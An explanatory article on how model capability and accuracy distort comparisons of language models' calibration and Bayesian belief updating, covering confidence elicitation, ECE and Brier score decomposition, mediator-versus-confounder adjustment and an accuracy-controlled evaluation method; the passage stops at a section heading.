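# Capability and calibration in language-model comparisons: when a stronger model's belief updates only look more rational

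## What is being compared and what a comparison could show

Language models assign probabilities to text. Evaluators use those probabilities, or the numbers a model writes when asked how sure it is, as stand-ins for the model's degrees of belief. Some researchers check whether these degrees of belief match how often the model's answers are right. Others check whether the beliefs change by the right amount when the model is given new evidence. Both groups compare models, and the larger or better-trained model often scores better.

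*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and found that larger models' updates generally fitted Bayes' rule more closely. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Larger models also know more, and their reported probabilities may be less erratic. Either difference could improve the fit even if larger models handled evidence no better than small ones. Anyone judging such a result or running the next study therefore needs to decide what counts as better updating before looking at the scores.

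### The basic quantities

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. Capability is how well a model performs across tasks, which evaluators usually summarise with benchmark scores. Size and training compute contribute to capability but are distinct from it.

Evaluators have to elicit a model's confidence because they can't observe it directly, and three methods are common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used all three in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. First, they showed each model its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Second, they asked it to mark the answer true or false and recorded the probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) that stood for "true". Third, they drew ten answers to the same question and calculated the share that matched the first one.

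These methods can give very different results, and so can different versions of the same method. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Rank correlations between the formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, well below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the formats measure the same thing. In the number format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies stated 90 or more, yet in about 27% of those cases the same model passed when given the choice. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model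 would have answered if it were 90% sure and its choices reflected that confidence.

Token probabilities have a similar weakness. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This changed the measured gap between stated and token confidence by about as much as the gap itself. So a claim like "the larger model is better calibrated" is incomplete without the elicitation method and, preferably, the prompt.

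A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Two common scores are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and lower is better on both. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after the evaluator groups answers by confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

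A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they fit the world. For example, a model that gives 80% to rain tomorrow and 40% to no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains, because the two probabilities add up to 120%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A belief update is the change in a model's probability for a claim after the model receives evidence. Measuring it requires a probability for the claim itself, not only for an answer the model has produced. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a general method for getting this probability, which is to ask the model whether the claim is true, then divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. In practice, "yes" and "no" can stand in for all the ways of assenting and dissenting.

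Bayes' rule determines how far such a probability should move. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under another. "Likelihood" here means the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not of the hypothesis given the evidence. The term is easy to misread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* entry calls it unfortunate.

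Suppose two hypotheses start at odds of 1:1, so each has a probability of 50%, and the evidence is three times as probable under the first. Multiplying the prior odds by three gives posterior odds of 3:1, so the first hypothesis now has a probability of 75%. If the prior odds had been 1:4 (20%), the same evidence would have given 3:4 (about 43%). Two models can therefore end with very different probabilities even though both updated correctly from their priors. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so in both cases the evidence adds log 3 to the log odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that this form gives a better grasp of the strength of evidence.

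### How the good properties come apart

A model can be calibrated and still give its user almost no information. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) repeats the textbook example of two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. *Calibeating* (2022) uses a similar pair of forecasts to argue that a calibration score is the wrong test for identifying experts, although calibration is still worth having.

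The difference shows up when someone acts on the stated confidence. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and their users face the payoffs of the answer-or-pass format. The first model gives 60% confidence every time. Its user should always pass, since 60% is below the two-thirds break-even point, and scores zero. The second model gives 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 45 of those 50 right, then gives 30% on the other half and gets 15 right. Its user answers only the first half and scores 35 points, which is 45 for the right answers minus 10 for the five wrong ones. Both models are calibrated and equally accurate, but only the second model's confidence helps its user decide which questions to answer.

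Real confidence reports show the same pattern. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037) than agreement among repeated samples (0.070). But agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well on their measure, and it had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' overall success rate of 28%.

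A model can also update coherently and reach the wrong answer. For example, a model might treat a symptom as three times as probable under disease A as under disease B, when it is actually three times as probable under B. Starting from even odds, the model would move to 75% for A after observing the symptom. Bayes' rule requires that update given the model's own likelihoods, but the correct figure is 25%.

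A model can be accurate but overconfident. If it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but states 100% confidence in every answer, it is overconfident by ten percentage points. A much weaker model that answers 30 correctly and always states 30% confidence has no calibration error. Small models tuned to follow instructions often combine low accuracy with very high stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

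### Five things that "more rational" can mean

This ambiguity also arises in weather forecasting. Brooks and Doswell (1996) summarise the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1993 distinction between three kinds of goodness in a forecast: consistency with the forecaster's own best judgement, quality (how well forecasts match observations), and value to the people who use them. Comparisons of language models need a somewhat finer division, because they involve updates as well as forecasts, and because people draw conclusions from them about how the models work.

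The most practical claim is that the stronger model's probabilities are more useful, meaning that people who act on them get better results. To support this claim, an evaluator needs outcomes and either a decision rule with stated gains and losses or a score that rewards probabilities for being informative as well as calibrated. The test questions should resemble the ones users will ask. The comparison should also include accuracy, since a model that is right more often is more useful. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that always forecasting the base rate of rain is calibrated, but finer predictions let people fit their decisions to what they stand to gain or lose.

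A narrower claim is that the stronger model's confidence tracks its own correctness better. Even a model with modest accuracy can have this kind of self-knowledge. To test the claim, the evaluator needs a correctness label for every answer, a test of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a way to control for the difference in accuracy between the models. Because confidence elicitation is unstable, results from a single prompt format are weak evidence.

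Another possible claim is coherence, meaning that the stronger model's updates agree with its own other probabilities. Testing this requires no answer key. The evaluator obtains priors, likelihoods and posteriors from the same model, in separate runs so that one report cannot influence the next, and checks them against Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues did this, so their finding is direct evidence for coherence and only indirect evidence for the other claims on this list. The test must also exclude trivial success. They point out that a model that gave every token the same probability would never update and would have no reason to, so it would score perfectly on a simple measure of error.

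Measuring how close a model comes to the correct posterior requires a standard from outside the model. This reference posterior is the probability that the evaluator treats as correct given the evidence. The evaluator can calculate it for a problem whose probabilities they set or, failing that, estimate it from a large number of real outcomes. A model can miss the reference because it lacks knowledge or because it reasons badly. Suppose a medical test result has a true likelihood ratio of 3, which a better-informed model knows but a weaker model puts at 1.5. Starting from even odds, the better-informed model moves to 75% and the weaker one to 60%. The better-informed model matches the reference, although both models correctly multiplied the prior odds by the likelihood ratio they believed.

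The most ambitious claim is that the stronger model reaches its posteriors by inference, rather than by recalling a similar case or picking up on the wording. Hofweber and colleagues call a system rational in the deflationary sense if it does what it is supposed to do. To be rational in the representational sense, its beliefs must also have arisen in the proper way from the proper internal states. Output scores are evidence about the first sense but only indirect evidence about the second, for instance when the stronger model's advantage persists on newly invented problems, with the likelihoods supplied and the wording varied.

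Examining a model's internal activations can help, but this evidence also needs a control. Ghosh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' activations from before they gave any answer, to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the classifiers usually worked within the first 5% of the network's depth. But in nine of eleven combinations of model and question set, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the internal classifier did at the depth where it first succeeded, so the early signal may reflect properties of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

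Hofweber and colleagues' more basic objection is that "rational" may be the wrong word for some of these models. On their account, coherence is a norm for states that aim at truth, whereas a model trained only to predict text aims at matching its training data, which contains contradictions. They therefore class such a model as arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Further training for truthfulness can bring a model under the norm, though even then they doubted that Bayesian updating applied to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what would count as a model's evidence. The models in the study by Imran and colleagues were trained only to predict text, so on this view the larger ones were more coherent but not more rational. Evaluators can avoid this dispute by reporting coherence, since whether a model's probabilities fit together is a fact about its outputs on either view.

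### What size changes, and by which path

A larger model could score higher than a smaller one for at least three reasons. Size and training add knowledge, which gives the model better priors and likelihoods and more correct answers. They may also reduce report noise, the scatter in a model's probabilities when the evaluator repeats or rewords a question. This noise makes updates fit the evidence less well even when the average report is right. Finally, they may improve the handling of evidence, meaning how well the model combines a prior and a likelihood it already has. Only this third improvement is what most people mean by better reasoning about evidence.

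Evaluators often try to get closer to that last path by first removing the influence of accuracy. Yang and colleagues do this and call accuracy a confounder. Strictly, a confounder causes both of the things being related. If doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients, age affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, so the analyst should adjust for it. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) calls a variable on the path from cause to outcome "a mediator of the effect, rather than a confounder".

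When model size is the cause being studied, accuracy is a mediator rather than a confounder. Yang and colleagues justify their method by analogy with a medical trial, with the identity of the model as the treatment, the correctness of each answer as the confounder and the calibration loss as the outcome. The analogy fails in one respect. A patient's age can influence which drug the doctor prescribes, but the choice of model helps determine whether an answer is correct, and correctness cannot influence which model gave the answer. Elsewhere they more accurately describe some of the gains from letting a model think before it answers as "mediated by improved answer accuracy". Their calculation is the same whether accuracy is called a confounder or a mediator, but the result has a different meaning.

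A developer's resources can confound comparisons between models of different sizes. A developer with more resources may train larger models and also tune them more carefully, which makes the effects of size and tuning hard to separate. Size can itself be a confounder when the question changes. If a researcher relates coherence to benchmark scores instead of to size, size becomes a common cause of both and may entirely explain the correlation.

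Adjusting for a confounder corrects an estimate, whereas adjusting for a mediator changes which quantity is estimated. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect as the response of the outcome when somebody sets the cause to a new value and lets everything downstream follow. The direct effect is the response when the variables in between stay fixed. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the outcome by 0.48 standard deviations in total. Of this, 0.35 is direct, and 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 runs through the mediator. A regression that leaves the mediator out gives 0.48, and one that includes it gives 0.35. If size were the cause, accuracy the mediator and a calibration score the outcome, 0.48 would be what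 a user gains from switching to the larger model, and 0.35 would be the part of the gain that does not come from its extra correct answers.

Which of these effects to report depends on the claim. A claim about usefulness needs the total effect, because users get the accuracy along with everything else. The claim about self-knowledge is closer to one about the direct effect. In Pearl's medical example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. Researchers want the pill's direct effect because it is a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect varies with how likely the women in the sample were to become pregnant. An effect of model size on self-knowledge that did not depend on how hard the test questions were would be attractive for a similar reason.

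An analyst cannot tell from the data alone that they have estimated the wrong effect. In an example from *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software library for causal analysis, an analyst mistakes a mediator for a confounder, adjusts for it, and gets a precise estimate of zero when the total effect is 10. Detecting the mistake requires outside knowledge of what causes what.

Adjustment can also enlarge a difference. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of education on breast cancer risk. More education raised the risk by 2 percentage points without adjustment for smoking and by 13 with it, because education also reduces smoking and the adjustment removed that protective path. When the path through the mediator is the stronger of two opposed paths, adjustment can reverse the sign of the difference. This could easily happen with language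 models. A larger model that makes fewer mistakes but is more confident in the mistakes it does make may have the better raw score but the worse score once accuracy is equal. Yang and colleagues found many reversals of this general kind. A reversal does not mean that the raw result was wrong about usefulness.

A direct effect is also hard to estimate because the evaluator has to choose the level at which to hold accuracy, and the answer can depend on that choice. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it does have one if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Similarly, calibration scores may not change linearly with accuracy, so a comparison at the smaller model's accuracy may give a different result from one at 80%.

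An unmeasured variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome can also mislead. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for the mediator can then make a direct effect appear where none exists. Question difficulty is an obvious candidate. Suppose two models answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and both give 90% confidence on every easy question and 60% on every hard one. The smaller model gets 20 easy and 40 hard questions wrong, and the larger gets 20 hard ones wrong and no easy ones. Averaged over its wrong answers, the smaller model's confidence is 70% and the larger model's is 60%. The larger model seems less overconfident about its errors only because they are all on hard questions, where both models give lower confidence.

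Accuracy is a poor measure of knowledge alone, because a model that handles evidence better will also answer more questions correctly on many tasks. Equalising accuracy therefore removes some of the reasoning advantage along with the knowledge advantage, and a null result no longer shows that the larger model reasons no better. For claims about reasoning, it is usually better to intervene on the unwanted paths before the test than to adjust for accuracy afterwards. The evaluator can put the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt, which leaves the models little room to differ in relevant knowledge, and can average repeated reports to reduce noise. Pearl describes a comparable measure in hiring, where a ban on asking applicants about their gender cuts the direct path from gender to the decision but leaves the path through qualifications open.

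## How accuracy alone changes a calibration score

The two standard confidence scores, ECE and the Brier score, both depend on accuracy. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore score better on both than a weaker model, even if the two report confidence in the same way.

### The two formulas

Suppose a model answers N questions. Let c be its confidence in an answer, and let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The formula for the Brier score is then

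Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

For ECE, the groups of answers are called bins. An evaluator might use ten, each ten percentage points wide. If bin b holds a share w_b of the answers, with average confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then

ECE = Σ w_b × |acc_b − conf_b|

Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, so ECE depends on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries. Two ECE values are comparable only if the evaluator used the same binning method for both.

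The Brier score needs no bins. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. ECE lacks this property, since a model can bring it close to zero by always reporting its overall success rate.

### Same confidence, different accuracy

The effect of accuracy is easiest to see when a model gives every answer the same confidence q. Call its accuracy a. All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE is the distance between the two numbers:

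ECE = |a − q|

For the Brier score, each correct answer contributes (1 − q)² and each wrong one contributes q². Weighting these by how often they occur gives

Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models always state 90% confidence. The first is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is 0.81 − 0.48 = 0.33. The second is right 85% of the time, so its ECE is 0.05 and its Brier score is 0.81 − 0.68 = 0.13. The second model's ECE is one sixth of the first's, although both models always state the same confidence.

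Higher accuracy doesn't always improve these scores. If stated confidence stays fixed, ECE improves only until accuracy reaches that confidence. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.05 at 85% accuracy and 0.10 at 100% accuracy. The Brier score improves with accuracy if the stated confidence is above 50% and gets worse if it is below 50%. Suppose two models always state 25% on four-option questions. One guesses and gets 25% right, for an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. The other gets 40% right but scores worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.2625.

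Low confidence can make a failing model's score look better for the same reason. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model answered only 23.1% of four-option questions correctly in Chinese, below chance. Its ECE in Chinese was the worst of any language tested, but its Brier score was nearly the best outside English, because the model gave low confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. *Beyond the Final Layer* advises against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance.

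Real models vary their confidence, but the effect doesn't depend on a constant q. Yang and colleagues prove a more general version for two models that share one distribution of confidence on their correct answers and another on their wrong ones, and differ only in how often they are right. The Brier score is then a straight-line function of accuracy. If both models are also overconfident in every bin, the difference in ECE is

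difference in accuracy × (1 − average confidence when right + average confidence when wrong)

Suppose two models state only 100% or 80% confidence. Both state 100% on three quarters of their correct answers and one quarter of their wrong ones. Their average confidence is then 95% on correct answers and 85% on wrong ones, and the multiplier is 0.90. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 85%, their ECEs are 0.31 and 0.085, a difference of 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. Yang and colleagues present this as a limiting case, since two real models will rarely differ in accuracy alone.

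### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score can be split into three terms, which makes it easier to see where accuracy comes in. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) credits the split to Murphy (1973) and applies it to language models' reports about themselves. If every answer in a bin has the same confidence, the average squared error in that bin is (conf_b − acc_b)² + acc_b(1 − acc_b). The first part is miscalibration. The second is the error that remains because some answers in the bin are right and others are wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the remaining algebra, which rewrites the second part using the overall accuracy a:

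Brier = Σ w_b(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ w_b(acc_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is called reliability, although a high value is bad. It measures the same mismatch as ECE, with squares in place of absolute values. The second term, resolution, measures how much the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy. High resolution is good, so the formula subtracts it. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. It peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time and falls to zero when the model is always right or always wrong.

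The two models that always state 90% have zero resolution, because all their answers fall in one bin. The weaker model has a reliability term of 0.09 and an uncertainty term of 0.24, for a total of 0.33. The stronger model has terms of 0.0025 and 0.1275, for a total of 0.13. More than half of the improvement (0.1125 out of 0.20) therefore comes from the uncertainty term, which does not depend on the stated confidence.

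The two models with confidences of 100% or 80% show that resolution can also change. The last row of this table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| | 60% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.310 | 0.085 |
| Brier score | 0.298 | 0.118 |
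| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.009 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.128 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both models, but the more accurate model has only a third of the other's resolution. Resolution can never exceed uncertainty, the variance in outcomes, which is small when a model is nearly always right. An evaluator who compared only resolution would wrongly conclude that the stronger model's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

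The uncertainty term causes less trouble when models forecast outside events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies the same split to forecasts on prediction markets. Two models that forecast the same markets face the same outcomes, so they have the same uncertainty term, and it cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. In question answering, the outcome is whether the model's own answer was right, so each model has its own uncertainty term. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) says the term is comparable only within one combination of model and dataset.

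That paper also shows how much of a Brier score can come from the uncertainty term. Qwen3-14B answered about 73% of trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.184. Its reliability (0.052) and resolution (0.059) almost cancelled, which left a score close to the uncertainty term (0.194). The three terms combine to 0.187 rather than 0.184 because the split is only approximate when a bin contains a range of confidences. The model would have scored about as well by stating 73% confidence in every answer.

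### Better calibrated, but no better at spotting errors

There is arguably nothing wrong with these scores. If two models always state 90% confidence, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%, the first is better calibrated. Its stated confidence is close to its accuracy, so someone who trusts that number will be less misled.

The good score correctly describes the model as a forecaster on this test, but it depends on the match between the model and the test. If the same model got 60% right on harder questions, its ECE would go back up to 0.30 unless it lowered its confidence, and the original test gives no reason to expect that it would. The score is evidence that 90% was about the right confidence for the original questions. Because the model stated 90% on every answer, right or wrong, the score is not evidence that it can tell when it is wrong.

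Recalibrating a model can lower its calibration error without making it better at choosing which questions to hand to a person. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested models on multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages. Answering the questions they were most confident about first, the models could answer only 7.6% before exceeding their error rate in English. Grimbly then recalibrated the models by applying an increasing function to their confidence in each language. This lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) in the African languages, but the share stayed at 7.6% because the function kept the answers in the same order of confidence.

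A model's estimates can also be poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, so a problem it solved usually had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. Someone choosing which conjectures to give the model could have used this ranking, though nine successes are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

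### What comparisons of real models have found

Yang and colleagues looked for the accuracy effect in eight pairs of models on five benchmarks. Three pairs set a small model against a larger one from the same family, and five set a model's longer reasoning mode against its shorter or non-reasoning mode. Across the 40 combinations of pair and benchmark, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.670, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. A larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a lower ECE relative to the other model in the pair.

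The arithmetic predicts this correlation, but it would look the same if stronger models were also better judges of their own answers. The interval is also probably too narrow, because several pairs share a model and all of them share the benchmarks. Holding accuracy equal gives better evidence for the arithmetic explanation, because doing so weakened the relationship and reversed many of the rankings.

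In a comparison of commercial models, the more accurate ones also tended to have better (lower) Brier scores and ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. Across the 15 models, the published averages give a correlation of −0.90 between accuracy and Brier score, and −0.79 between accuracy and ECE. Without the worst-scoring model, the correlations are about −0.9 and −0.7. The paper nevertheless concludes that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially across model families", partly because the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score.

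They also found that the larger model in a generation always had the lower Brier score, and took this as a sign that scale improves calibration. In the Claude and Gemini pairs they cite, the larger model was also more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and an accuracy of 76%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a score of 0.145 and an accuracy of 69%. Those accuracies give uncertainty terms of 0.182 and 0.214, so the uncertainty term accounts for about three quarters of Opus's advantage.

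Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103, but Gemini was right 83% of the time, which gives it an uncertainty term of only 0.143. Gemini's confidence reports improved on that term by 0.040, while Opus's improved on its term of 0.182 by 0.079. By this measure, Opus's confidence was considerably more informative, and Gemini matched its score by answering more questions correctly.

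*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the choice of score matters. It examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety track anything other than general capability. One test used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and two calibration scores, reversed so that higher meant better. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the reliability term, had a correlation of only 20.1%. Among base models, which have only been pretrained, the correlations were 98.6% and 2.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that the Brier score is a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model but highly misleading across models.

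Unlike the one above, their Brier score averages the squared error over all the answer options, so it also depends on how much probability a model gives to the options it did not choose. The split they use to explain the correlation applies to the single-confidence version. The explanation very likely carries over, but the 95.5% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for Brier scores based on stated confidence.

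Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, also found little connection between accuracy and calibration error. They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and used the probability each model gave to the token for its chosen option as its confidence. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21, which they describe as no correlation. But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the result doesn't rule out a relationship as strong as the one Yang and colleagues later found. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with AUROC, at 0.83.

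The relationship between accuracy and calibration can reverse from one dataset to another. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an early large comparison of 30 models, includes two similar tests of common-sense question answering. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA (correlation above 0.8) but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag (correlation above 0.85).

### Calibration as a by-product of training

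Training alone can also make a model well calibrated at any level of accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how this happens. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model is correct if that group matches the right answer.

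Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that comes next. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that on a class of questions with two possible answers, a model gives 70% probability to one answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. A miscalibrated model can therefore always reduce its expected loss by adjusting its probabilities, without learning anything new about the subject of the questions.

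The theory has three steps:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, which raises or lowers the probability of the top answer according to how confident the model is, would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. Pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, with proofs only of weaker versions.
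3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. To lower the probability of every phrasing of "Paris", it has to change its first word, so it needs to know in advance how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Here too, the proof covers a weaker claim.

A model can become calibrated without reasoning about whether it is right. It needs some internal estimate of what it is about to answer, and training to minimize the loss adjusts its confidence to match its accuracy.

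The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction after reinforcement learning, which doesn't use a proper loss, or when a model reasons step by step and can't predict its final answer at the outset. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two factual datasets, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those below 1 billion parameters, and their calibration error didn't correlate with accuracy.

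Models tuned to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one series of models built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with a proper loss were better calibrated than a version then trained on human preferences without a proper loss. On mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. The most common answer among the 50 samples was nearly always right on the easier problems, but it was often only modestly more common than the others.

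The theory covers only confidence measured by sampling, not the numbers a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is also limited to questions that resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on, for example, TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the scores. For example, if two models are 60% and 85% accurate and their confidence always equals their overall accuracy, both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.1275. Among models that are right more than half the time, the Brier score usually improves with accuracy even when calibration is perfect. ECE and RMS calibration error change with accuracy only if confidence doesn't change to match. This difference is enough to explain the contrast Ren and colleagues found between their two scores.

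How confidence is elicited affects whether it rises with accuracy. Stated confidence tends to stay near the top of the scale whether or not the model is right, which is close to the case of constant q, so a more accurate model gets a lower ECE almost automatically. Token probabilities and agreement among samples have more room to rise as a model gets better at the task. The correlation is strong in the ConfidenceBench results, which use stated confidence, and weak in the two 2024 studies, which use the models' own probabilities over the answer options, which fits this account. Yang and colleagues averaged over stated and unstated forms of confidence, and their correlation falls in between.

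Base models that answer directly have little calibration error, so higher accuracy can hardly reduce it. Overconfident models have more, but their accuracy limits how much. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 40 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the most it can exceed it by is five. Among the overconfident models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, accuracy had little relationship with calibration error apart from setting this limit.

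High accuracy limits how much overconfidence can add to expected calibration error (ECE), but this limit doesn't apply to underconfidence. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.123 for Llama 3.1 70B at 95.7% accuracy. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of that, so most of the error must be underconfidence. Llama 3.3 70B had an ECE of only 0.039 at a similar accuracy of 95.0%.

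The weak correlations that the 2024 studies found among chat models are still puzzling, because these models had been through the kind of training that produces overconfidence. One likely reason is that the studies pooled models from many developers, whose training methods may produce different amounts of overconfidence at the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared models within a family, where training methods vary less. No study has varied the score, the elicitation method and the training stage on one set of models, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It is also incomplete, because the two common-sense tests from 2022 gave opposite results even when all three were the same.

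An evaluator can check how much of an improvement in calibration score came from accuracy by reporting each model's average confidence beside its accuracy. If two models are overconfident in every bin, each model's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose ECE falls from 0.30 for the smaller model to 0.10 for the larger one. If average confidence stayed at 90% while accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the whole improvement came from extra correct answers. If accuracy stayed at 60% while average confidence fell from 90% to 70%, the improvement came from the larger model reporting lower confidence, which is a real change in calibration.

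## Comparing confidence with accuracy held equal

Reporting average confidence beside accuracy shows where an improvement in calibration came from, but not how two models would compare if they were right equally often. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method for that comparison, called Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE). It compares the models in three ways.

### How ACE works

Suppose a stronger model A and a weaker model B answer the same questions and give a confidence for each answer.

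In the shared-outcome comparison, which the paper calls Instance-Aligned, the evaluator keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, so the models have equal accuracy. The evaluator then calculates ECE or the Brier score on those questions. Yang and colleagues are especially interested in the questions that both models get wrong. They argue that if the stronger model is more confident on these, its good overall score may hide worse overconfidence about things neither model understands.

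The reweighted comparison (Distribution-Aligned) keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. If the accuracies are a_A and a_B, the weights on A's answers are

correct answer: a_B / a_A

wrong answer: (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A)

Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 50. To match B's accuracy, we weight each of A's correct answers by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 80 correct answers then have a total weight of 50, as do the 20 wrong ones, so A's weighted accuracy is 50%. B's answers keep a weight of 1.

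In the shared-pool comparison (Candidate-Aligned), the evaluator changes the task by pooling the two models' answers to each question and asking both models how likely each answer is to be correct. Both models therefore rate the same set of right and wrong answers. This comparison can also expose self-preference, where a model gives its own answer more confidence than a better-supported alternative.

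### What Yang and colleagues found

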